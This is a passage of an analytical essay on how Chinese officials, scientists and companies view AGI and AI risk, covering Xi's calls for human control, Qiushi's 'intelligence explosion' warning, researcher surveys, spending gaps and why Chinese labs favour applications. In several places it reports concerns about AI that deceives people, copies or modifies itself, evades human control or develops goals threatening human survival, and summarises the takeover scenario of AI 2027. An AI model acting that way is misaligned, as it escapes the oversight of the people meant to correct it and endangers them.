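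Peng complained that some developed countries had the accelerator pressed to the floor. Zeng replied that a country might create the first superintelligence alone, but could not make it safe for everyone without cooperation. He wanted an international body with real power to coordinate AI governance, and he thought technologically advanced countries had a particular duty to prevent blind development. He said it was better to slow down a little and get the safety foundations right than to rush humanity into a danger it could not recover from. The English version, subtitled "Better slow than sorry", is China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026).

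Zeng was more direct at the World Peace Forum in Beijing that July. He said the risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction had always existed, and that people must never forget their duty to control AI, according to a report by the Shanghai news site Guancha that Sina carried.

Zeng is a scientist and does not set policy, but the *People's Daily* published his argument that superintelligence could be a catastrophe, and its own commentator took the subject seriously. The interview supports ChinaTalk's Believer on the narrow point that prominent people in China think such AI is possible.

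### Xi Jinping and his security minister

Xi himself addressed the risks of AI on 17 July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In a passage translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He asked officials to pay attention to both "endogenous" and "derivative" risks, roughly those that arise within the technology and those that follow from its use. ChinaTalk concluded that he had put technical AI safety on the highest policy agenda.

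"Controllable" is a common word in Chinese technology policy, where it often means that foreign suppliers can't cut off a technology. Zhipu used it in that sense when it went public. Xi's sentence is clearer because he specified human control. But he was much less specific than the regulators had been, and at least in that passage he didn't mention a leap in intelligence or a machine that competes with people.

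The rest of Xi's message was optimistic. A Xinhua commentary divides the speech into four points, and risk is the second, after openness and innovation. The commentary presents AI as a new engine of growth that should be a "trusted tool" for humanity. Two days before the speech, the Party journal *Qiushi* published a commentary on a similar theme under the pen name Wen Ping. Its original Chinese title, which Sinocism includes with its translation, means "Let technology always be a human tool".

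After calling for human control, Xi also indirectly criticized American chip controls, saying countries should jointly oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI.

The government may have been considering a response to the danger that required a greater sacrifice. ChinaTalk cites a Reuters report from 7 July that regulators were considering restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Chan had named an end to free releases as one sign of a government racing to AGI. If Beijing imposed the restriction, it would weaken his case, though a government might also hold back a model because it was useful for hacking.

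State Security Minister Chen Yixin published one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI on 13 September, in a magazine that the cyberspace regulator manages. According to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), he wrote that adversaries could use AI to "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security". He expected them to spread rumours with deepfakes and social media bots, collect state and commercial secrets, and find flaws in critical systems. NDTV reports that he named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's infrastructure.

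Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen did not mention human extinction. She concludes that Beijing's more immediate nightmare is people using AI to tear society apart. Chen's focus partly reflects his job, since a security minister could be expected to write about foreign enemies and threats to Party rule. He gave those subjects most of his space, but that doesn't show that he dismisses the regulator's scenario.

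In Chen's account, AI is dangerous because it does what an enemy wants. A country that fears such a weapon has a reason to acquire one, and Beijing responded that way to Anthropic's Mythos, which can find security flaws automatically. The Chinese government reacted to its release with alarm and urged domestic companies to match it, according to Mint, and in August Zhipu said it had done so. Chen called AI the "core engine" of a technological revolution and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States.

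### "Fearmongering" and containment

The day after Chen's article, a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival. Amodei had published his essay on pacing two days earlier. Chen didn't mention the American calls, and Bloomberg found no sign that he had timed his article to answer them.

The charge of containment has some basis. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the world. Beijing had little reason to object to a slowdown by American companies alone, which would have helped Chinese labs catch up. But Amodei proposed the slowdown together with chip controls and other measures to keep China behind, so officials in Beijing could reasonably doubt that he was thinking only of safety.

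But the charge doesn't explain the warnings. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic over work on AI that improves itself, so he was unlikely to be protecting the company's lead. Zeng had also recommended slowing down in the Party's newspaper eight months before Amodei did, though he was mainly addressing the countries with the most advanced technology.

The foreign ministry spoke of fearmongering on the same day that the cyberspace regulator published the update mentioning deceptive AI. Beijing was therefore rejecting the American remedy and questioning the motives behind it, while its own regulators continued to warn about some of the same behaviour.

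Some Chinese media did not treat the American warnings as a trick. On 10 September Guangming Online carried a *Global Times* report (translated by David Cowhig) on three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The headline included "Doomsday Warning", but the report added that the researchers did not consider the danger imminent. The same day, *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), published by Guancha (观察者网), explained at length why OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought nobody had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning advanced AI. The writer compared researchers to gardeners who grow a model without being able to explain what happens inside it, and concluded that people might be losing both understanding and control of AI. Editors could have had mixed motives, since these stories also make American companies look reckless.

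The *New York Times* found more cynicism among people who work in Chinese technology. According to Minval's Russian-language summary of its report, the prevailing view in the industry and the media was that American companies were using "fear marketing" to slow down Asian competitors. Jie Cai, a researcher at Tsinghua, said the industry often ignored the debate because it thought AI was still at a very early stage.

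Some engineers at leading Chinese labs likewise told the *Wall Street Journal* that they thought the danger was distant, and researchers at those labs said they still trailed American labs by months or more. Zilan Qian suggested to the paper that people at American labs may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced. If she is right, Chinese engineers should become more worried as their models improve, even if Chinese politics doesn't change. She also said that researchers in China have less of a culture of evaluating AI's effects on society, which better models alone wouldn't change.

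Two other explanations in Minval's summary are less convincing. One is that the Party can hardly imagine a technology stronger than the state, because the state can cut off a city's electricity or take away people's phones. Such measures might stop an AI system running in a single Chinese data centre, but they would do little about an open-weight model that people had already copied around the world, and Chinese companies publish many such models.

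The other explanation is cultural. Liang Fang, who works on AI safety at the Beijing consultancy Concordia, said that Chinese tradition regards everything, including people and AI, as part of nature, so technology seems more like a companion than a destroyer. This may describe the attitude of many researchers, but the government's framework raises the possibility of an AI that competes with humanity for control.

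Chinese labs also discuss safety. Tang Jie told Zhipu's staff in July that the company would invest in "extreme safety governance" as well as self-improving AI. The *Wall Street Journal* reports that this investment included billions of dollars to understand how AI makes decisions. Even $2 billion would be more than six times what Zhipu spent on all research and development in the first half of 2026, so the promise deserves little weight until there is some evidence of spending.

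### One dialogue with two names

Later in September, Xi met Trump in Washington, and their governments agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI. The American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September, along with a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. It said both governments had agreed to the term. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune.

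China's foreign ministry responded politely, saying that it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the new term. According to the headline of CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), it also respects the change. China can respect the American term without adopting it, and if it had accepted the term, it would probably have used it in its own statement.

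Trump's officials use "super intelligence" as their word for AI, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) explains. Their use of the term therefore does not mean that Washington wanted to discuss superintelligence while Beijing wanted to discuss ordinary AI. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" in official documents and gave regulators 60 days to define the new term, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

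An American document about "super intelligence" may therefore be about AI no more advanced than a chatbot. Chinese translators now have much the same difficulty with this phrase that English translators have with 通用人工智能. A literal translation may wrongly suggest that Washington believes in machines far more capable than people, but translating it as "AI" may lose the meaning when an official does mean superintelligence.

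The Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao objected to the new name on economic grounds. He argued in the policy journal *Cultural Aspect* that heavy spending on AI had not produced broad efficiency gains outside the technology sector, especially in America, and that a new name would not change this. He also cited Polanyi's paradox, the observation that people know how to do many things they can't fully explain. In his view, current models are largely limited to repetitive tasks that people can explain fully.

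DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng also thinks AI depends too much on explicit instructions, but he treats this as the next research problem on the way to AGI, while Jiang takes it as a reason to doubt the grand name. Jiang's test for AI is whether it makes the wider economy more productive, which is close to the spirit of AI Plus.

### "Intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*

On 16 November, the Chinese publication *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to the LessWrong forum post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls it the strongest language on risks to humanity's survival to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

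jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". *Zhineng* means "intelligence", and *baofa* can describe a volcano erupting, a war breaking out or sales suddenly taking off. Chinese has another word, *baozha* (爆炸), for what a bomb does. A "burst" might mean only that AI is getting better very quickly, as Yu Xiaohui had described in the same journal in May, and not that it is improving itself.

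The translation affects whether *Qiushi* was endorsing the theory of recursive self-improvement. Under either translation, the warning describes AI that develops its own goals and is powerful enough to threaten human survival, which a series of better chatbots would not normally do.

It is harder to judge how much the article reveals about policy. *Qiushi* is the Party's theory journal, and its editors are unlikely to have printed this warning by accident. But it publishes people of different rank, from Xi to Yu, who heads a think tank under a ministry. The cautious reading, which jacquesthibs shares, is that the article expresses the journal's view and doesn't signal a change in policy. The article did not call for AI development to slow down.

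Sheehan and the cautious readers can both be right, because he was comparing language and they were looking for a decision. The ideas had appeared before. The regulator had described a sudden leap in intelligence, the commentary on its website had mentioned human survival, and Zeng had discussed superintelligence whose aims might depart from human expectations. *Qiushi* took ideas from specialists and put them before the officials who read it for political guidance. Publication there makes it easier for other officials to discuss the danger openly. It is also good evidence that the Party doesn't consider the subject absurd, but weak evidence that the leadership expects an intelligence explosion soon.

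The article appeared three days before Xi met Trump again. The timing could have been deliberate, but *Qiushi* comes out twice a month, so it may be a coincidence.

### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In Xinhua's account, relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He had used nearly the same words about human control in July, but this time he was asking the American president directly. China's record of the meeting also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

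The American account was more specific about military uses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI", and that SI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Trump told reporters the next day that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails".

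These versions are compatible, since keeping people involved in military decisions is one way to keep AI under human control. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had already agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend that principle to other major military action, which would be important if both governments confirmed it. The short Chinese record gives little further detail. The White House had not yet released its own record when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared, so the American version came from what officials told journalists.

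AI chips were among the most closely watched issues before the meeting, but CNA also reports that they were missing from both the Chinese record and Trump's opening remarks. On 16 November, the day of the *Qiushi* article, the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely through data centres in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. After the meeting, Bessent said America would restrict sales of advanced chips. Trump suggested elsewhere that China might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones existed.

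Neither leader had to concede much to agree that people should control AI, but a deal on chips would have required Washington to give up some of its lead or Beijing to accept staying behind. The leaders' next chance to discuss either subject was the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they were expected to meet again, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

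A week after Shenzhen, Fu Xiaoqiang, another senior figure in China's security establishment, wrote about AI on the front page of the *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School. Fu heads a think tank linked to the intelligence services. "Technology runs ahead and institutions behind," he wrote, according to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), a Portuguese-language report. The dangers the report lists are mostly those that worried Chen, including deepfakes, the manipulation of public opinion, and countries that use their technological superiority to contain rivals. Fu wanted faster legislation and stronger central leadership by the Party. He also proposed a national network that would use AI to detect threats in real time.

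## What surveys, text studies and spending figures show

Chinese officials and founders have made such varied statements about AGI that selected quotations can support almost any view of the country. Some researchers have tried to be more systematic by comparing collections of documents, polling AI experts, or measuring spending and user numbers. Much of this work predates the models of 2026, and few of the researchers asked people in both countries the same question.

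### Comparing what people write

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements about the most dangerous kinds of AI. They began their Chinese search with 通用人工智能 (the ambiguous term for general AI) and added terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They gave priority to officials and to senior academics who advise them. Their Chinese examples include a paper by Peking University computer scientists, who expected an intelligence explosion to be catastrophic by default, and a 2024 security standard that calls for companies to be cautious with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The American examples include a request from four senators that congressional committees define AGI and work out how likely it is.

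Chinese scientists and regulators were therefore writing about these ideas more than two years before *Qiushi* warned of an "intelligence explosion". But the collection can't show how common the ideas were, because Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks. Their search could have produced much the same quotations whether ten Chinese experts in a thousand had made such statements or five hundred had. Wasil and Durgin call their findings illustrative.

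Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). In April 2024 they gathered 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them line by line in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or remedy discussed, then rated the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak. Overlap was strong on unreliable systems and on users' lack of information about how AI works, and moderate on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon. The Chinese documents showed some concern about AI that acts autonomously, copies itself or evades human control, but the American documents discussed these dangers much more widely.

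The two sets of documents differ in ways that affect this result. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's order on AI, which the Trump administration has since rescinded. AI companies supplied only 22 of the American passages, compared with 115 of the 241 Chinese ones. So the study largely compares Biden's officials with a mixture of Chinese companies and regulators. It is also out of date on loss of control, because China's internet regulator published its first loss-of-control scenario five months after Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents.

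Their ratings also depend on judgment. Two of the researchers rated each case separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but they didn't calculate how often they agreed. The study is about risks, so it doesn't show whether the documents' writers expected AGI.

### What Chinese media left out of *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*. In their scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people, while DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, tries to catch up with an American one. Researchers then searched Chinese news sites, forums, video platforms and blogs for reactions to it, concentrating on the first few days after publication, and analysed nine items.

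The most prominent item was an article on Sina Finance and The Paper, a Shanghai news site. It included the scenario's timeline, in which AGI arrives in July 2027 and humans are close to losing control by December, but removed everything about China. Three of the other items also left out the rivalry between China and the United States. The remaining five mentioned at least some of it. They included a discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, which had about 155,000 views and in which several people complained of anti-China bias. One blogger labelled the scenario science fiction and covered the theft of AI models and even Taiwan, but only 24 people had viewed the post two weeks later.

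The article on the two mainstream sites suggests that its writer or editors were nervous about the contest with America but not about superintelligence, which they described in alarming detail. Outsiders don't know whether they chose to cut the material or were told to. Nine items from about a week are also weak evidence about Chinese media in general.

Chinese experts' public statements have some value as evidence despite censorship. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay about three senior scientists, accepts that prudent experts avoid contradicting the Party and that some repeat messages they have been told to promote. But experts have considerable freedom where the Party has not settled on a view. Most of the statements in the essay were in Chinese, often in speeches to Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad, so they were probably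 not meant to reassure foreigners. Logogram does suspect that some experts comment on AI safety mainly to look far-sighted.

### When researchers expect AGI

Surveys should be better evidence of what people believe than collections of statements, because respondents are asked directly. For the best-known comparison by country, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied in the spring of 2016. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimate for a 50 per cent chance of this was 28 years (2044) among Chinese respondents and 76 years (2092) among Americans.

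On this evidence, Chinese researchers expected human-level AI to arrive almost half a century sooner than American researchers did. But Grace and colleagues assigned people to countries by where they took their first degree, and many of the Asian respondents were studying or working outside Asia.

The answers also depended heavily on the wording. Respondents from Asia gave 30 years for machines that could do every task, but 109 years for ones that could do an AI researcher's job. Those estimates are inconsistent, since AI research is one of the tasks. North Americans gave 74 years for every task and 124 for AI research. The gap between the regions was therefore 44 years for every task, but only about 15 for AI research, the job that matters most to recursive self-improvement.

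Researchers' expectations have since changed quickly. In October 2023, Grace and a larger team surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The respondents put the 50 per cent date at 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. The 2047 figure combines all countries, so it doesn't show whether Chinese and American researchers still differed. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI, and no expert has a track record of predicting AGI.

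Zeng Yi, who argued in the *People's Daily* for slowing down, ran a survey inside China in the summer of 2021. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports 1,032 valid responses, gathered online and partly through contacts on WeChat. Only 29 per cent of the respondents worked in AI research or development. The survey used "strong AI" to mean either human-level AI or superintelligence. Over 76 per cent of the AI specialists thought it was achievable, and the date that all respondents chose most often was 2050. About 68 per cent of all respondents thought strong AI would threaten human existence, but 77 per cent thought people should develop it.

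Zeng and Sun concluded that Chinese researchers expect strong AI somewhat later than their foreign colleagues, but the figures they cited can't show this. They noted that about 89 per cent of respondents chose "after 2120" or an earlier date, while an earlier foreign survey had placed its 90 per cent mark at around 2109. Because "after 2120" has no end date, the 89 per cent includes everyone who expected strong AI at any time. Other researchers have since misread the same figure as meaning that 90 per cent expected strong AI only after 2120.

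Better evidence on short timelines comes from Zeng and Sun, who asked 63 respondents with honours from Chinese AI and computing organisations what level of animal intelligence autonomous AI could reach by 2030. Fewer than 5 per cent, or about three people, chose the human level, and about a fifth chose the fruit fly. They answered more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and many may have changed their minds since.

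No survey since then appears to have asked a large group of AI researchers in China when they expect AGI. Individual forecasts can't replace such a survey, though some have been steady. Logogram reports that Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has predicted since 2015 that AGI will arrive around 2045. That is almost the same as the Chinese median in the 2016 survey and much later than OpenAI or Anthropic expects.

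### Students and university researchers

Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) polled 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024, many of whom will go on to influential jobs. Half agreed that AI would one day be more intelligent than people, and about a third disagreed. Tsinghua students, who said they knew more about AI, were more doubtful than those at Peking University. An earlier American poll found that 67 per cent of adults thought smarter-than-human AI was at least moderately likely. But the polls used different answer scales, so an American who chose "moderately likely" might have chosen a neutral answer on the Chinese scale.

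Only 17 per cent of the students thought AI could threaten the human race, compared with the 68 per cent in Zeng and Sun's survey. The wording probably explains some of this difference. Zeng and Sun asked whether strong AI would be dangerous, so people could answer yes without expecting anyone to build it. Corvino and Li asked how worried students were about machines with AI. The students had to supply their WeChat accounts to get paid, which may have made them cautious about political questions such as regulation but is less likely to have affected their answers about machine intelligence.

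Neither survey covers the people who build China's leading models. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only one came from a Chinese university, and none represented a leading Chinese lab. The professor from China said that when he raised the idea of an intelligence explosion on the social network Weibo, people didn't think it was possible or thought it was years away. He described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented".

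He was less sceptical himself, and predicted that once AI could carry out whole research projects, humans would become the bottleneck and companies would do everything they could to remove them. Field and colleagues warn that their international evidence is too limited for firm conclusions.

Their interviews reveal a problem with many comparisons between the countries. Researchers at the leading American companies said they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement at work. Academics were more sceptical, and one PhD student said people who raised the idea at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants from Germany and Britain also described more doubt there than in Silicon Valley. An analyst who compares Chinese professors with staff at Anthropic may therefore mistake a difference between universities and AI companies for a difference between countries.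 A fair survey would put the same questions to researchers at DeepSeek and OpenAI, and to professors at Tsinghua and Stanford.

### What the spending ratio measures

Without such a survey, analysts often infer belief from spending. Alibaba's three-year plan for cloud and AI infrastructure, which covers 2026, averages about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. That is about 41 times Alibaba's annual figure.

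The ratio of 41 compares the combined planned spending of four American companies with Alibaba's alone. The four planned to spend an average of about $181 billion each, roughly ten times as much as Alibaba. This comparison is approximate because Eddie Wu has promised to exceed Alibaba's plan, and the American totals include other investment, such as Amazon's warehouses. But even if Alibaba spent twice what it planned in 2026, the average American company would still spend about five times as much.

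A company's spending depends on what it wants, what it can afford and what it can buy, so the spending gap doesn't mean that American executives believe in AGI five or ten times as strongly. Suppose a Chinese company wants 100,000 advanced chips and can afford 60,000, but can obtain only 20,000. It buys 20,000, and would still buy 20,000 if its managers lost half their confidence in AGI and wanted only 50,000. The purchase shows that the company wanted at least 20,000 chips, but not how many more it would have bought without restrictions.

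Qian considers the supply of advanced chips and memory the main limit on China's computing power. Chinese companies also have less money than American ones. According to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion on 2 January 2026, about 30 per cent of Apple's value. An American company can match Alibaba's spending with a much smaller share of its resources.

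Comparisons in dollars can also exaggerate differences in effort. Qian puts pay at leading Chinese labs at roughly an eighth of the American level, and reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. At those pay levels, Anthropic's payroll would have been about 160 times DeepSeek's, with only 20 times the staff. Chips are different, since Chinese companies don't get them at an eighth of the price.

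American spending is somewhat better evidence of what American companies want, because they have more money and fewer restrictions. CSIS describes it as a bet on AGI that much of the American economy now depends on. Without investment in information-processing equipment and software, the economy would have grown by only 0.1 per cent in the first half of 2025. But ordinary customer demand also explains part of the spending. Capital budgets don't show which projects the companies would cancel if they stopped expecting AGI, so they don't show how much of the $725 billion depends on it.

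### Which country uses AI more?

If China has chosen applications over AGI, one might expect it to lead in using AI. Many American commentators contrast the countries this way. CSIS cites Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu, who argue that AGI distracts American technology companies while China concentrates on near-term uses. But CSIS finds it unclear whether China has any advantage in diffusion, because surveys give contradictory results. It compares three:

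| Survey | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83 per cent | 65 per cent |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use at surveyed organisations in Greater China and North America | 56 per cent | 57 per cent |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4 per cent | 26.3 per cent |

China leads in the first survey, the second is practically a tie, and America leads in the third. The surveys were conducted at different times and define "use" differently. In a survey of organisations, a bank with 10,000 employees counts as one user of generative AI even if only its marketing department has tried it, while in a survey of individuals the same bank might add only 20 users. The survey with the largest Chinese lead also found American organisations slightly ahead in fully implementing generative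 AI, a stricter measure than use.

In the McKinsey survey, Greater China probably leads North America only in the share of people who use AI for work but not privately. CSIS reports that 25 per cent of respondents in Greater China regularly used AI for work, compared with 15 per cent in North America. Another 31 per cent in Greater China and 42 per cent in North America used it both for work and privately, which brings the totals to the 56 and 57 per cent in the table.

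China has more AI users than America because its population is larger. From Microsoft's percentages, CSIS calculates that about 150 million working-age people in China use AI, compared with 58 million in America. These totals matter to a company that wants customers or user data, but the percentages are a better guide to how far AI has spread through each society.

China has a much clearer lead in factory robots, with about 2.03 million in operation in 2024 compared with 394,000 in the United States. This supports the view that Chinese industry automates quickly, but many factory robots repeat programmed movements and need no advanced AI. Some of America's AI adoption also depends on models developed in China. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service.

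These surveys measure how much people use AI, while AI Plus and its targets show what the Chinese government wants. Beijing could be giving adoption priority even if China is behind, since a government that thought its companies were slow to use AI would have good reason to set targets. But the claim that China already leads in diffusion needs a specific measure, such as factory robots or the total number of users. On Microsoft's measure of use per person, the United States, whose labs talk most about AGI, is also ahead of China in everyday use.

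## Why applications come first for most of China's AI sector

China's government and most of its AI companies give applications priority over AGI, though China doesn't clearly lead in using AI. There are at least six possible reasons for this priority: a shortage of chips, impatient investors, the rewards officials offer, the advantages of following American labs, different ideas about what AI is, and official language that makes AGI research look like something else. Several could be true at once, but they predict different exceptions to the pattern, and different results if China had plenty of chips or money, so we can partly test them.

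### Scarce chips

A company with few advanced chips can't compete by training the largest model, so it makes models that need less computing power and looks for customers who want them. Brookings counts American export controls, tighter budgets and government policy among the main causes of China's approach.

There is strong evidence that scarcity makes Chinese labs efficient. Moonshot, for example, has a reasoning model that stores its parameters as four-bit numbers. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits each but about 500 at four bits, so it can run on far fewer chips. DeepSeek's V3.2 reduces computation by having each word draw on only part of the earlier text. It nearly matched GPT-5 on difficult reasoning tasks, probably with much less computing power.

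Efficiency alone doesn't lead to applications, because a lab could spend what it saves on AGI research. But at Alibaba, according to Lin Junyang, customers had first claim on the chips. He told the AGI-Next meeting that American computing power might exceed China's by 10 to 100 times. Suppose an American lab has 100,000 chips, a Chinese lab has 5,000, and each needs 4,000 to serve its customers. The American lab has 96,000 left for research and the Chinese lab has 1,000, so a 20-fold gap in total chips becomes a 96-fold gap in research chips.

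The chip shortage helps explain why Chinese companies focus on applications, but it doesn't explain why the government prefers them. The State Council was already telling planners to focus on applications in 2017, five years before the broad US export controls of October 2022. Beijing has also made the shortage worse. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying it. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which suggest that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China.

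### Investors who want early returns

Chinese start-ups have had less money than American ones, and many of their investors wanted quick returns. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025, put Alibaba's investment in Moonshot at $1 billion and Microsoft's in OpenAI at $14 billion. AsianFin's *Chinese Venture Capitalist Calls AI Applications "Shell Wrappers"* (2025) reported that GSR Ventures, the sceptical investor Zhu Xiaohu's firm, pulled out of several humanoid robot companies that year because it saw too little commercial potential. Although the government is especially keen on robots, investors like Zhu favour only applications that will soon have paying customers.

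Tencent's Yao Shunyu said at AGI-Next that American companies are more willing than Chinese ones to pay for business software, so many Chinese teams look for customers abroad. Graylin estimates that MiniMax gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from selling access to its models internationally.

But if software earns little in China, applications are a poor way to satisfy an impatient investor. Yao offered a better account of how weak demand affects research in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026). He imagined a well-paid engineer with ten tasks a day. A strong model gets nine right and a weaker one gets five. The employer will pay more for the strong model because finding and fixing mistakes takes time and money. Most people who chat with an AI system notice little difference, and Yao said that more intelligent models often don't bring a consumer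 product more daily users.

A company that sells to businesses has a commercial reason to build more capable models, while one that serves consumers may do better by adding features. Because China's business market is weak, its AI developers have much less commercial reason to make their models more capable. Zhipu fits this account, because it put research first after paid AI coding became its main source of income.

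DeepSeek's history only partly fits the idea that investors are the obstacle. Liang Wenfeng had his own money and put AGI first, but that research also found a market. After the R1 model came out, many companies and government bodies connected it to their internal systems, and business customers are now DeepSeek's largest source of revenue, according to ChinaTalk. In 2026 outside investors accepted Liang's terms too. They may have been patient only because he had already succeeded, but Chinese investors evidently will pay for AGI research in some circumstances.

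Pressure from impatient investors explains the focus on applications much better for start-ups than for the giants. Tencent could afford to invest heavily in DeepSeek, so it can hardly need quick returns from AI to survive, yet it also stresses applications.

### What officials reward

American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes how local officials in China win promotion by delivering visible results in strategic sectors before their terms end. A mayor who helps a steelworks reduce defects with AI can cite that result when seeking promotion, but a successor would get the credit for AGI research that took fifteen years.

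Local rewards also favor applications. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for a product that manufacturers or heavy industry can use. In January 2026 the industry ministry and other agencies set national targets for AI in manufacturing. They want 1,000 industrial agents and 500 demonstration projects by 2027, in fields such as steel, cars and medicines.

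Xi Jinping has similar priorities. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. ChinaTalk's Skeptic noted that when Xi met business leaders in early 2025, the best seats went to companies that make physical products, such as Huawei, Xiaomi and the carmaker BYD. China's ageing workforce and need for higher productivity give the government good reasons to put applications first, whatever it thinks about AGI.

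This explanation predicts that official support for applications would have begun before the chip controls and continued as AI improved. The national plans from 2017 to 2026 show this pattern, so it is the best explanation of the government's own behaviour.

This explanation is less convincing for the leading labs. Hangzhou's larger reward is worth about $700,000, roughly 0.2% of what Zhipu spent on research and development in the first half of 2026. But officials can influence companies in other ways. In The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School points out that business leaders depend on the state for licences, credit and access to policymakers. In 2020 the authorities suspended the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and Jack Ma largely disappeared from public view for five years.

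Government support isn't limited to applications. Hangzhou subsidises up to 60 per cent of the cost of computing, and Shanghai offers vouchers for 80 per cent of training fees, which a lab could put towards a frontier model. American Affairs concludes that the central government hasn't yet chosen a single approach to AI.

Regulators have also held applications back. Baidu had a demonstration version of its chatbot, Ernie, in March 2023, but had to wait months for new rules and a licence before releasing it to the general public. Beijing wanted to get AI into use, but it also wanted to control what the chatbot told people.

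### Letting American labs go first

Exploration is expensive because most new ideas fail. If a lab tries ten ideas at $100 million each and only the last one works, it has spent $1 billion. A rival that hears which idea worked can skip the other nine and spend $100 million or less.

If Chinese labs are following this strategy, they should be quick to adopt proven methods and slow to try unproven ones. Yao described this pattern at AGI-Next. Once others had shown that pretraining (a model's initial training on large amounts of data) worked, Chinese teams were confident they could master it within months. They were more hesitant about long-term memory and continual learning, because nobody knew whether these were possible.

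Lin made a similar point about electric cars. Wealthy Americans bought early ones even though the roofs leaked, he said, while wealthy Chinese people would have preferred something safe. Yao also cited electric cars, as an industry in which China took up a proven idea and often did it better. The two remarks fit together, since American buyers had already paid for the flawed early cars by the time China took up the idea.

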